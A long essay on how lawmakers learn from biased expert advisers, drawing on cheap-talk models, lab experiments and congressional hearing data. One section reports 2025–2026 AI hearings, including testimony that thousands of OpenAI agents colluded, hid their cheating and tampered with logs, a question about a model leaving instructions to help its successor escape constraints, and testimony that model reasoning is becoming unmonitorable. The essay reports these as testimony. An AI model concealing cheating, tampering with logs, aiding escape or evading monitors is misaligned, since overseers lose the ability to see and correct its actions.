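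The method works even when advisers aren't neutral on the whole question, and few are. If the developer wants the rules on testing and chip sales loosened by the same amount, it is still neutral about which of the two would benefit more from a little extra strictness, so it gains nothing by lying about that. However large the advisers' biases are, the method fails only when they lie along the same line, in either the same direction or exactly opposite ones. It therefore fails with an alarmed expert and a dismissive expert who disagree only over how strict the law should be.

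Battaglini's draft illustrates this with an example from the political scientist David Austen-Smith. When the House debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups supplied a great deal of information about health and pollution but almost none about the economy, while the car industry argued almost entirely about unemployment. Each account was selective, but the House learned a good deal about both subjects. The theory assumes that lawmakers know which way each adviser leans and that the advisers know the facts. The draft shows that advisers still report honestly when there is a small chance that one is mistaken, but on frontier AI that chance isn't small.

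### How students handled conflicting advice

We can't tell from theory alone which of these outcomes to expect, because each is consistent with rational behavior. Battaglini and colleagues therefore ran the two-adviser game alongside the one-adviser game described earlier. Of the 320 students in the main experiment, 120 played under an open rule with two advisers, 120 under a closed rule with two advisers and 80 under an open rule with one. Each group played 30 rounds at a bias of either 10 or 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. In every round the computer drew a number that only the advisers saw. They sent messages at the same time, and another student, acting as the legislature, chose a policy.

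Dividing the losses by 10,000 puts them on the same scale as the predictions. The table compares the scaled losses with the predictions for lawmakers who ignore conflicting advice, as Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed, or punish whoever caused the conflict, as in Krishna and Morgan's version.

| | Bias | Predicted, ignoring conflicts | Predicted, punishing conflicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
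| One adviser, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0308 | same | 0.0134 |
| Two advisers, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Two advisers, closed rule | 0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.0013 | 0.0131 |
| One adviser, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0608 | same | 0.0383 |
| Two advisers, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0427 | 0 | 0.0307 |
| Two advisers, closed rule | 0.2 | 0.0187 | 0.0107 | 0.0368 |

More bias reduced the information conveyed, and doubling the bias roughly tripled the loss in all three settings. The increase was statistically significant in both two-adviser settings, which counts against Krishna and Morgan's prediction that bias should make no difference under an open rule. The experiment did not show that a closed rule conveys more information. At the smaller bias, the legislature did somewhat better under an open rule because the student who wrote the bill under the closed rule usually got their preferred policy, with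 60% of policies matching the proposer's favorite and only 3% matching the legislature's.

A second adviser helped less than either theory predicts. Average loss was 30% lower with two advisers than with one at one level of bias and 20% lower at the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only four sessions or matching groups for each setting, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. But it would probably not have missed the sixfold improvement that Gilligan and Krehbiel's version predicts at the smaller bias.

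The advisers' exaggeration explains part of the shortfall. It put their two messages on opposite sides of the truth in more than 95% of rounds. At the smaller bias, the policies they wanted were 20 points apart, but their messages averaged 48 points apart. At the larger bias, the policies were 40 points apart and the messages averaged 75. Many advisers sent 0 or 100. When one sends 0 and the other sends 100, the average of their messages is 50 whatever the truth is.

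The students in the legislature's role sometimes responded by giving up, which Battaglini and colleagues call the confusion effect. At the larger bias, they chose a policy within half a point of 50 in 11% of rounds, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5%. Students with one adviser did this much less often. The advice they followed was biased, but it rose and fell with the true number, so it kept them from the worst mistakes. A second adviser added so little in large part because students with one adviser did far better than the theory predicts.

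### What this means for a balanced panel

A committee that seats an alarmed expert next to a dismissive one sets up something close to this game. Both experts have reason to exaggerate, and the further apart they are, the less a lawmaker can learn by averaging their views. A lawmaker who disregards both keeps their original view.

When members of Congress give up on resolving a dispute between experts, they usually pass nothing rather than settle on a midpoint. An expert who wants no new law can therefore succeed without persuading anyone, by making the subject look hopelessly disputed, while an expert who is alarmed has to win the argument. A panel with one witness on each side tends to favor the one who wants no new law.

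Lawmakers can still learn from such a panel. When two people who want opposite things agree on a fact, the fact is probably right, so lawmakers can usefully ask the dismissive expert which dangers are real and the alarmed one which are overblown. Asking for ranges instead of single answers may also help. In a follow-up version of the closed-rule game, the adviser who commented on the bill could name a range instead of a number. At the smaller bias the loss fell to 0.0075, significantly less than the 0.0134 with one adviser, but at the larger bias the improvement wasn't significant.

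Choosing witnesses who disagree about different things may also help. Battaglini and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by three of them, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in which receivers facing a simple problem with more than one dimension did make better-informed decisions with two senders than with one.

The laboratory game differs from a hearing in two ways. The students could not ask questions and the advisers could not respond to each other, whereas good cross-examination can reveal which of two witnesses is bluffing. The advisers also knew the truth, so they disagreed only out of self-interest. Experts on frontier AI often disagree sincerely about forecasts, so lawmakers who ignored both sides would lose real evidence along with the exaggeration.

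### Committees that learn from lobbyists

Technical information about frontier AI usually starts with a company and reaches the chamber through a committee. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) models this chain. The chamber first chooses the committee's leanings and the rule for amending its bill. A lobbyist who knows the facts then talks to the committee, the committee proposes a bill, and the chamber votes on it. The best leanings and amendment rule depend on how far the lobbyist's wishes are from the chamber's.

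If the lobbyist's bias is at most 1/6, the chamber should appoint a committee with exactly the lobbyist's preferences and give it a closed rule. The chamber loses less this way, even though the arrangement looks like capture. At a bias of 0.1, a company speaks frankly to a committee that shares its aims, and every law is 0.1 too mild, for a loss of 0.010. If the chamber questioned the company itself, it would get the coarse answers described earlier, for a loss of 0.031.

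When the lobbyist's bias is between 1/6 and about 0.32, the chamber should still use a closed rule, with a committee that is biased in the same direction as the lobbyist but less strongly. If the lobbyist's bias is 0.2, for example, the best committee has a bias of about 0.145, and the chamber's loss is 0.038, compared with 0.061 if it dealt with the lobbyist directly.

For a bias between 0.32 and 0.5, the chamber should switch to an open rule and choose a committee that leans against the lobbyist. Suppose a company wants a mild law and the committee wants one a little stricter than the chamber does. When the company says the risk is high, the committee passes this on. When the company says the risk is low, the committee sometimes reports that it is high anyway. These false alarms help the chamber for the same reason as the garbled messages in *Noisy talk*. But at a bias of 0.4, the best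 such committee reduces the loss only from 0.083 to 0.080, and it never removes more than about 13% of the loss at any bias in this range. Above 0.5, no committee helps.

These results rest on the strong assumption that existing law is so bad that the chamber will always accept the committee's bill under a closed rule, which in effect lets the committee decide. If many members are content with no AI law, a closed rule is a much weaker reward.

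Congress also doesn't appoint a new committee for each lobbyist. Ambrus and colleagues found that when the committee already exists and the chamber can choose only the rule, a closed rule can be best only if the committee leans the same way as the lobbyist. If it leans the other way, the chamber should always keep the open rule. A standing committee on AI would hear from developers who want milder law than the chamber does and from campaign groups who want stricter law, so whichever way it leaned, it would lean against some of its informants.

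The theory has had one test on real votes. Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, looked at 541 House votes on whether to pass a bill between January 2001 and January 2011. They couldn't see which lobbyists were behind each bill, so they treated its sponsor as the informed party. They estimated preferences from scores that place members on a left–right scale based on their voting records. The committee chair's score represented the committee, the majority leader's score represented the chamber, and a sponsor's bias was the distance between the sponsor's score and the majority leader's.

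They found the expected link between sponsors and committees. In 128 of 175 cases where a bill fell under several committees, the lead went to the one whose preferences were closest to the sponsor's. A sponsor one unit further from the majority leader had a committee about 0.6 units further away, and this held when they measured preferences in other ways. The result for closed rules was weaker. As the sponsor's bias rose from zero to 0.45, the estimated chance of a closed rule fell from over 90% to 60%, as the theory predicts. But the effect was no longer significant when they compared bills within the same committee and Congress, and it disappeared when they used a different set of ideological ratings.

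Even the stronger result doesn't show that committees pass on information. The test uses the majority leader to represent the chamber, which assumes that the House does what the majority party's leadership wants. Leaders who simply favored their allies would also send an ally's bill to a friendly chair and protect it from amendments.

### Do committees serve the chamber, their own members or their party?

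The informational theory has three main rivals. According to the distributive theory, committees exist so that members can trade favors. A member from a farming district joins the Agriculture Committee, defers to other committees on their subjects and expects the same in return. Giving each committee power over its own subject makes these bargains enforceable. An AI committee formed this way would attract members whose districts have data centers or AI companies, and it would be good at protecting those businesses.

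Krehbiel wrote *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) largely to dispute this view. The argument depended on whether committees are preference outliers, meaning that their members' preferences are far from the full chamber's. Favor-trading should produce outliers, because members choose the subjects they care about most. A chamber that wants information should avoid outliers, because advice becomes less informative as the adviser's bias grows. Krehbiel calls this effect the outlier principle, and the laboratory results support it.

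The evidence on actual committees is mixed. Krehbiel compared members' ratings by liberal and conservative campaign groups and found that most House committees did not differ significantly from the chamber, but about a third did, including Armed Services, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Labor. Londregan and Snyder (1994) concluded that committees often were outliers and that this contradicted the informational theory. Ambrus and colleagues list three other studies that found many outliers and one that, like Krehbiel's, found no convincing evidence of a general pattern. Poole and Rosenthal (1997) reported that most committees in most Congresses were not outliers, but that after the early 1950s House Democrats on four committees, including Agriculture and Armed Services, became less representative.

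Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. A general left–right score can miss a committee whose members are typical of the chamber on most subjects but unusually keen on the one they oversee. These scores would also be a poor guide to how worried members are about losing control of AI. Determining whether a new AI committee was an outlier would require finding out its members' views on AI.

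If Battaglini is right, even a committee of outliers could be informative. When a law has several dimensions, how much advisers reveal depends on the direction in which they lean, so two committees with strong views could together tell the chamber everything they know, provided those views concerned different questions. A commerce committee keen to protect the industry and an armed services committee keen to buy its products might do better together than either would alone. The chamber would need to know what each committee wants and discount its advice on the questions where that interest biases it.

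In the party theory, associated with Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, committees are instruments of the majority party. Leaders give seats to loyal members and use committees to control which bills reach the floor. This theory fits the recent history of the House better than the idea that the chamber uses closed rules to reward expertise. The share of special rules that restricted amendments rose from 16% in 1975–76 to 45% in 1985–86, and by the 2000s most bills that reached a final vote came to the floor under restrictive rules. Nothing suggests that committees' expertise grew to a similar extent over the same period. In a dissertation on how leaders get these rules passed, McKissick (2024) describes the modern House as a "hollow chamber" whose ordinary members vote for rules that take away their own power to debate and amend.

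According to the bicameral rivalry theory, committees make lobbying more expensive because a lobbyist must win over a committee as well as the floor in each chamber. The added expense either protects Congress from outsiders or lets members charge them a higher price. On this view, a committee can serve its purpose without learning anything about its subject.

In 2001, the political scientists Tim Groseclose and David King compared all four theories with the known facts about Congress and found that none fitted every fact. The same committee can study a subject, look after its members' districts and take instructions from party leaders. How much it learns depends on which of these it mostly does. If party leaders decide which bills get a closed rule, a member considering spending years on frontier AI has to guess whether those leaders will want the resulting bill.

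## Who is heard at committee hearings, and to what end?

A committee learns mostly from its witnesses, and its chair has the final say over who testifies. The rules guarantee the minority party at least one day of each hearing for its own witnesses. If committees exist to inform the chamber, chairs should use their final say to find people who know the facts. Research on past witnesses suggests that chairs do this mainly when they have no bill to defend and their party holds the White House.

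### Whom committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, sorted into 18 types by employer or organization. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. State and local governments supplied 11%, corporations 9%, think tanks and universities 8%, trade associations 6% and labor unions 2%. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977–78, but by 2018 the number testifying in Congress had fallen to around a fifth of its peak.

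The researchers also estimated how much "analytical information" each type of witness provides, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could prove false, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted how many of a witness's words came from a list of words typical of reasoning and factual inquiry. Among witnesses, federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap is small. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, a federal official uses about 32 more of the listed words than a private citizen does.

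A word count also can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. A company witness who gave a precise but wrong figure for how often a model misbehaves would score well. In a companion paper, *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You criticized their own earlier method for giving every word equal weight and ignoring double meanings, and replaced it with one based on human judgements. The new method still measures the kind of statement, not its accuracy.

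The witnesses a committee invites depend on whether it already has a bill. When it doesn't, federal officials, researchers and corporations make up a larger share of the witnesses. When it does, the committee calls more witnesses of more kinds, and the share from unions, trade associations and membership groups rises. Ban and colleagues explain that a chair with no public position is free to learn, while a chair with a bill wants to find out who will support it and build a case for it. Members of Congress have already proposed several frontier AI bills, so if this pattern holds, hearings on them would have a smaller share of researchers and a larger share of interest groups.

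Party control matters too. When the president's opponents control the House, officials' share of witnesses at hearings on legislation falls by 2.6 percentage points, while researchers' share rises by 2 points, about a fifth of its usual level. The drop in officials is concentrated in subjects that the president emphasizes in State of the Union speeches. The political appointees and career staff who do testify also share significantly less analytical information. Other witnesses don't change in this way. On many subjects a professor can replace an official reasonably well, but on frontier AI the government's testers may have results that no university has.

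Committees also need staff who can find the right experts. Until 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies at committees' request. The new Republican majority in the House then ended its funding and cut committee staff. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the OTA most, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the others. After the cuts, the share of the two committees' witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees. Because the affected group had only two committees, something else particular to them, such as a new chair's preferences, could explain part of the fall.

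In their 2024 book, *Hearings on the Hill*, the same researchers found that testimony is more analytical when more members attend and speak, and less analytical when the committee is more polarized. In House hearings on climate change, officials and academics also cited more research than other witnesses.

Good witnesses don't guarantee a good forecast. The book opens with a Senate health committee hearing on 3 March 2020, at which four senior officials, including Anthony Fauci, testified about the new coronavirus. The chair, Lamar Alexander, stressed the need for accurate information but also said "most people in the United States are at low risk". Within weeks, much of the country had shut down.

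### One-sided hearings and speeches to voters

A committee can call well-informed witnesses who all agree. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) classified 21,830 congressional hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of the total. They called a hearing "positional" if the testimony gave only one side of a debate, and "exploratory" if it gave more than one side or offered analysis without personal opinion. They also recorded whether a hearing dealt with a problem, a proposed solution, or how agencies were carrying out existing policy.

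Overall, 31% of hearings were one-sided and 56% did not address a proposed solution. Hearings on science and technology were about as balanced as the rest, with 29% one-sided, but 69% of them did not address a proposed solution.

*Congressional dysfunction* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2016) reported that members were receiving more one-sided information than before. The later breakdown by subject shows that the trend was significant for only five of 19 issues, including health and trade. Science and technology hearings became more balanced, by about 2 percentage points with each two-year Congress, but the share of them about solutions fell by about 4 points per Congress, the steepest fall of any subject. There were only 309 science and technology hearings over 40 years, so a few could shift the figures noticeably.

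The test for balance is also easy to pass. A hearing counts as exploratory if a single witness disagrees with the others, so a panel of four allies and one token opponent is classed the same as an evenly split one. A panel of two experts who exaggerate in opposite directions also counts as exploratory, though in laboratory experiments listeners often learned little from such advisers.

A one-sided hearing can cause trouble even when nobody disputes its main point. At a 2015 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on a bill against human trafficking, four senators and four campaigners testified, all in favor, and none discussed the text in much detail. Democrats noticed that the bill limited spending on abortion services only when it was about to reach the floor, two months after its introduction. It passed 99–0, but only after a long partisan fight. If one witness had gone through the text critically,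 the fight might have come much earlier, in committee.

Members may also use hearings to address voters rather than learn from witnesses, a practice political scientists call grandstanding. Ju Yeon Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (2017) cites a classic study of the 1946 Senate hearings on price controls, in which members only reinforced the views they had arrived with.

*When Do Politicians Grandstand* (Park, 2021) measured grandstanding in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. A statement counts as grandstanding if it praises or denounces someone, takes a position on policy or asks a question meant to embarrass the witness. Online workers who had passed a test made 30,000 comparisons between pairs of passages, each time choosing the one with more grandstanding. Park trained statistical models on these choices and used the models to score about a million statements from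 0 to 100. On 300 passages not used in training, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.70.

Park finds that the same member grandstands more in the minority than in the majority. The difference on Park's grandstanding score is 0.6 points when the president's opponents control the House and 1.3 points when one party holds both the House and the presidency. The score's standard deviation is 4.3. Chairs score more than four points lower than other members. Members also grandstand more on committees that deal with foreign affairs and national security, where the president dominates, and on powerful committees such as Appropriations, where chairs propose most of the bills. Park concludes that members grandstand when they lack the power to make law. The same reasoning might apply to select committees without power over bills, but Park did not test them separately.

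When members grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, their share of the vote tends to rise, according to a later finding by Park reported in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). Few voters watch hearings, but members can use newsletters and social media to repeat what they said there.

In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) also report that hearings about a problem score about 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than hearings about a proposed solution, and about 1.4 points higher than hearings on existing policy. A committee investigating AI risk can more easily attract expert witnesses before it has a bill, but its members are also more likely to make speeches at them at that stage.

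Science and technology hearings had the lowest average scores of any subject, which is encouraging, but the data end in 2016 and technology has since become more political. At a Senate hearing on child safety in January 2024, one senator told the head of Meta that he had "blood on [his] hands", and two others questioned the head of TikTok about his citizenship.

### Public hearings on AI, 2023 to 2026

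The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings in 2023 on how to regulate AI. Five of the nine witnesses worked for companies, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, was drafting a framework for legislation with Senator Josh Hawley. *Hearings on the Hill* quotes Blumenthal as saying he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Ban and colleagues present this as an example of testimony informing policy. It also fits their finding that chairs who already have a proposal use witnesses to build a case for it.

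In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard four people who had worked at or helped govern OpenAI, Google or Meta. One of them, William Saunders, testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. OpenAI had little reason to disclose such a problem, but an investigator with access to its records could have checked his claim.

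The table shows three hearings from 2025 and 2026 at which members asked about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Hearing | Witnesses came from | Companies or industry bodies |
|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 12 June 2025 | Microsoft, Securin, Trellix, Cranium AI | 4 of 4 |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Google, Frontier Model Forum, Corridor Security, Electronic Frontier Foundation | 3 of 4 |
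| Senate disaster management subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, AI Futures Project, Georgetown University, Dragos | 1 of 5 |

Eight of the 13 witnesses spoke for industry, compared with about 15% from corporations and trade associations in the records from 1960 to 2018. None was a serving federal official, although officials are usually the largest group. Three hearings are too few to establish a pattern, and officials have testified about AI elsewhere, but no witness at these hearings could tell members what the government's own tests had found.

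The industry witnesses at the two House hearings mostly described dangers from attackers. In 2025 Jonathan Dambrot, whose company Cranium AI sells security for AI systems, warned that a "compromised or maliciously directed AI agent" could carry out cyberattacks at machine speed, as MeriTalk reported. In 2026 Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, warned that foreign competitors could train their own systems on an American model's answers and leave out its safety protections, according to New Kerala (2026). These dangers are real, but witnesses can blame them on someone other than the developers.

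The 2026 hearing put useful facts on the record. Written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese group using an AI agent against Asian technology firms. The agent mapped its target and switched between hacking tools by itself. Google's witness, Sandra Joyce, testified that the company had confirmed for the first time that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. According to a summary by Legis1, Jack Cable of Corridor Security said that only 6% of the 1,500 flaws disclosed through Anthropic's model had a fix. The committee's own summary, headed *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership* (2026), had a different emphasis. The majority therefore also helps decide what people hear about a hearing afterwards.

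Loss of control became the main subject only after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had missed the first signs of its agents' conspiracy in late May, so even if it had testified on 4 June, its witness might honestly have had nothing to report. There was plenty to discuss by the Senate hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined an invitation to it, according to Hawley, who chaired it. The witnesses were two outside evaluators of AI models, a former OpenAI researcher, a law professor and an executive from Dragos, an industrial security firm.

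At the hearing covered in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for any damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was concerned that companies might never report many incidents. Most of these points concern what the law should do, which fits lawmakers who already accepted that the danger was real.

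Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the fullest account of the facts. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and those that joined the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs, and the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of this larger effort. The main numbers were already public, but the hearing let senators question someone whose organization had investigated.

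Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told lawmakers that there had been several rogue groups of agents, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This may have been the most useful testimony of the day for lawmakers, because it helped them judge how much weight to put on METR's investigation, the best independent evidence they had.

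The witnesses' forecasts were harder to use. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said it could happen within two years. No witness argued that the danger was small. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos came closest, saying that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily inventing new kinds. By Lewallen and colleagues' rule, his testimony might be enough to make the hearing exploratory, but senators heard nobody challenge the forecasts.

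Five days later the New York City Council held a hearing before all 51 of its members on a package of AI bills, the first hearing of its kind since 2022. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, and Jacob Coxon voluntarily. Kokotajlo repeated a warning from the Senate hearing, that AI companies may apply "duct tape that will fall off later" and think they have solved a safety problem. Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

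Councillors had no way to test these private judgements. The former employees were more useful when they described what they had seen. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. Turner described sending Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and said that Google signed the deal before its policy executives had finished evaluating the proposals.

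OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta admitted that they could not quantify the worst-case risk, according to Stan (2026) in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. That answer may well be honest, but it is also safe for the companies, since any figure would make headlines. Either way, lawmakers can use it, because a company that can't estimate a risk has little basis for calling it small.

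### What openness, oaths and deadlines add

Much of what these witnesses said was already in print or could have been sent in a letter. One defence of hearings is that, besides informing the members in the room, they leave a record that other lawmakers, journalists and rival experts can use. Senator Warner's claim about the Mythos model drew a correction only because he had made it publicly, and a company that reassures a committee in 2026 may have to explain itself in 2028. But a record helps only if someone reads it, and the text of the trafficking bill was available for two months before Democrats noticed the provision they objected to.

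Witnesses may also have to swear to tell the truth, as they did at the June 2026 House hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. An oath makes lying about a fact riskier, so lawmakers can trust a sworn statement about a test result more than a press release. It adds much less to the reliability of forecasts, because insincere ones are hard to expose. It also doesn't make witnesses volunteer information that nobody asks about.

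An oath doesn't bind people who don't appear. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 written questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it.

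The third defence is that a hearing gives members a reason to prepare, since they must question an expert in public on a fixed date. The evidence for this is indirect. Testimony is more analytical when more members attend and speak, but Park found that members also grandstand more at such hearings. Important subjects probably attract both the best witnesses and the most speeches, so neither result shows whether members prepared. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has published proposals for more hearings that aren't tied to legislation, and for professional advisory boards that don't answer to the chair. The boards could help members prepare and would reduce the chair's control over what a committee hears.

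The September Senate hearing shows how a good question can draw out technical information. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways that were partly not English and not fully understandable. Asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Several bills before Congress assume that outsiders can inspect what AI models are doing, but Hobbhahn, whose job is to inspect them, was telling senators that the means of doing so were already failing.

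## Are experts and lawmakers franker behind closed doors?

An outside evaluator such as Hobbhahn can answer senators bluntly in public with little personal risk. An AI company executive has to consider how investors, customers and competitors will react, and a senator may not want to admit in front of voters to not following the answer. Both sometimes speak more freely in private, which is the usual argument for closed forums, but closed forums also remove the pressure to be honest that an audience can create.

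### One executive, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study an informed speaker who can address two listeners separately or together. One of two things is true, and nobody can check what the speaker says. Each listener wants to choose the action that fits the truth, but the speaker may prefer a different action.

Suppose an executive knows whether a new model is dangerous. Lawmakers will pass a strict law if they think it is and a mild one if they think it isn't, and investors will act on what they believe too. For each audience and each possible truth, we can write down a number for how much better off the executive is when that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the executive would rather deceive that audience.

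In private, an audience can trust the executive only if neither of its two numbers is negative. If one is negative, the executive would lie in that situation, and because the audience knows this, it can't rely on the same statement even when it is true. In public, the executive has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the total across both audiences matters. The table gives invented numbers for three companies.

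| | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Who can trust a private statement | Who can trust a public one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | lawmakers −2, investors +3, total +1 | lawmakers +2, investors −1, total +1 | Neither | Both |
| Company B | lawmakers −1, investors +2, total +1 | lawmakers +2, investors +1, total +3 | Investors | Both |
| Company C | lawmakers +1, investors −3, total −2 | lawmakers +2, investors +3, total +5 | Lawmakers | Neither |

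Company A's investors want powerful models and take danger as a sign of power. In separate meetings, the executive would tell lawmakers that every model is harmless and tell investors that every model is powerful, so neither group would learn anything. In a joint meeting, claiming that a model is dangerous brings in investment but also a strict law. The investment is worth more to a company that has a powerful model to spend it on, so the executive gains from the claim only when it is true. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect mutual discipline.

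Company B wants to hide a danger from lawmakers but wants its investors to know about it, perhaps because surprised investors would pull out at the worst moment. Having investors in the audience makes the executive honest with lawmakers too.

Closed doors help at Company C. The executive would warn lawmakers about a danger in private, for instance because a strict law would also bind reckless competitors. But a warning that investors could hear would frighten them away, so when they are listening the executive calls every model safe and lawmakers learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the person being recommended will read it.

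Before agreeing to a private session, lawmakers need to know who else would hear a public one and what those people want to hear. They should also be wary of letting the speaker choose between the two. Suppose that, when unsure, lawmakers leave the law alone and investors keep investing. If Company A's executive says nothing, the company gets a mild law and the money, an outcome worth 3 to it if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is safe. An honest public statement is worth 1 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to refuse to speak in public but to be willing to make meaningless statements in private. An executive who declines an open hearing but offers a private briefing fits this pattern, although a pending lawsuit could lead to the same behavior.

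With only two possible truths, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together, but this doesn't hold in general. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three kinds of speaker and found cases where private talk conveys information but no public statement is credible. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* provides some laboratory evidence that listeners affect each other, since adding a second audience to a cheap-talk experiment changed what senders told the first.

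### Why people posture when others watch

Audiences also judge the speaker. In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) models representatives who bargain for constituents unsure of their loyalty. In public, a representative can prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even if this makes the talks more likely to fail. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, constituents are instead unsure of the negotiator's skill. When constituents can watch, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to pass for skilled ones, which causes more delay and disagreement. The wish to look loyal or skilled could also lead a member of Congress to attack a witness whose evidence the member privately finds convincing.

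The economist Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that being observed can also make people conform. Suppose the public thinks that a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that an expert is equally likely to be good (right nine times out of ten) or bad (no better than a coin toss). Good experts would call the model dangerous 34% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. The public's estimate of the chance that an expert is good therefore falls from 50% to 40% if the expert says "dangerous" and rises to 57% if the expert says "safe". An expert who wants to look competent has a reason to say "safe" whatever the evidence shows. If the public thought danger was likely, the same pressure would discourage experts from saying "safe".

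The pressure would ease if the public could wait and see who was right, but with catastrophic risk it usually can't. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) say in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* that the problem arises when the adviser understands better than the audience how actions lead to results. They add that most countries don't let citizens request the working papers behind a decision until the government has carried it out, so that leaders can get honest advice first.

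### Hiding what lawmakers know from lobbyists

Confidentiality can also improve the evidence that companies provide. *The Value of Confidential Policy Information* (Minaudier, 2022) models a policymaker who investigates a question before a lobbyist presents evidence on it. The lobbyist wants the same policy whatever the truth, and can design any test but must report the result. A lobbyist who knows what the policymaker has found will supply just enough evidence to sway the decision, while one who doesn't know has to allow for a more skeptical policymaker, which can mean providing stronger evidence.

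For example, suppose lawmakers will accept a mild law if they think a model is at least 50% likely to be safe. After their staff's research, their estimate is equally likely to be 40% or 20%. The company designs a test that every safe model passes and some dangerous ones pass too. If it knows the estimate is 40%, it chooses a test that two thirds of dangerous models would pass. If it knows the estimate is 20%, it needs a stricter test that only a quarter of dangerous models would pass. In both cases a pass raises the estimate only to 50%, so the test doesn't improve lawmakers' decisions. They choose wrongly 30% of the time on average, the same as with no test.

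If the company doesn't know where lawmakers stand, the lax test will persuade only the less skeptical ones and produce a mild law 40% of the time. The strict test can persuade both kinds and produces a mild law 47.5% of the time, so the company chooses it. The less skeptical lawmakers, who started at 40%, then get better evidence than the company needed to persuade them, and the average error rate falls from 30% to 17.5%. The company loses influence, because it would have got a mild law 60% of the time if it had known lawmakers' views.

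Minaudier finds limits to this benefit. Lawmakers may have to make their own research less precise to keep the lobbyist uncertain about what they know. As lawmakers become more expert, the value of confidentiality to them first rises and then falls. The model also assumes that the lobbyist can't hide an unfavorable result, which AI companies often can.

Minaudier's main example is the Congressional Research Service, which kept its reports confidential for many years and agreed to publish them only in 2018. It had argued that publication would expose its authors to more pressure from parties and special interests. In Minaudier's model, confidentiality might also have made lobbyists supply better evidence.

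In this model, it helps to hide lawmakers' findings from the company. A closed forum with executives in the room does nearly the opposite. The executives hear the questions and can work out how skeptical each lawmaker is, while outside critics hear neither the questions nor the answers. A private briefing from government testers, with no company present, is closer to what Minaudier recommends.

### Central bankers, delegates and students under observation

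The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets in private. In 1994, as Woolley and Gardner describe in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, it began releasing verbatim transcripts of its meetings, with a delay of about five years. The committee had already published its members' votes, but members now knew that outsiders would one day read their arguments too.

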